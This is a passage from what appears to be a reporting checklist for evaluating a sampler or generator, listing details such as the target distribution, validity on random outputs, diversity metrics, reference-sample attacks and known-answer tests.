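- the target distribution, with the scale on which it is uniform or the formula for its weights;
- validity on a stated number of random outputs, with no selection of the best ones;
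- the similarity rule behind each diversity or coverage score, and whether the researchers also used that rule to train or choose the generator;
- the attacks behind the reference sample, their settings and number of restarts, and how many solutions each one found that the others missed;
- the smallest region that the reference sample could be expected to detect, and with what probability;
- the number of outputs in each region, next to the number that the target predicts;
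- the results of the same tests on a problem with a known answer, both for a correct sampler and for one with a region removed.
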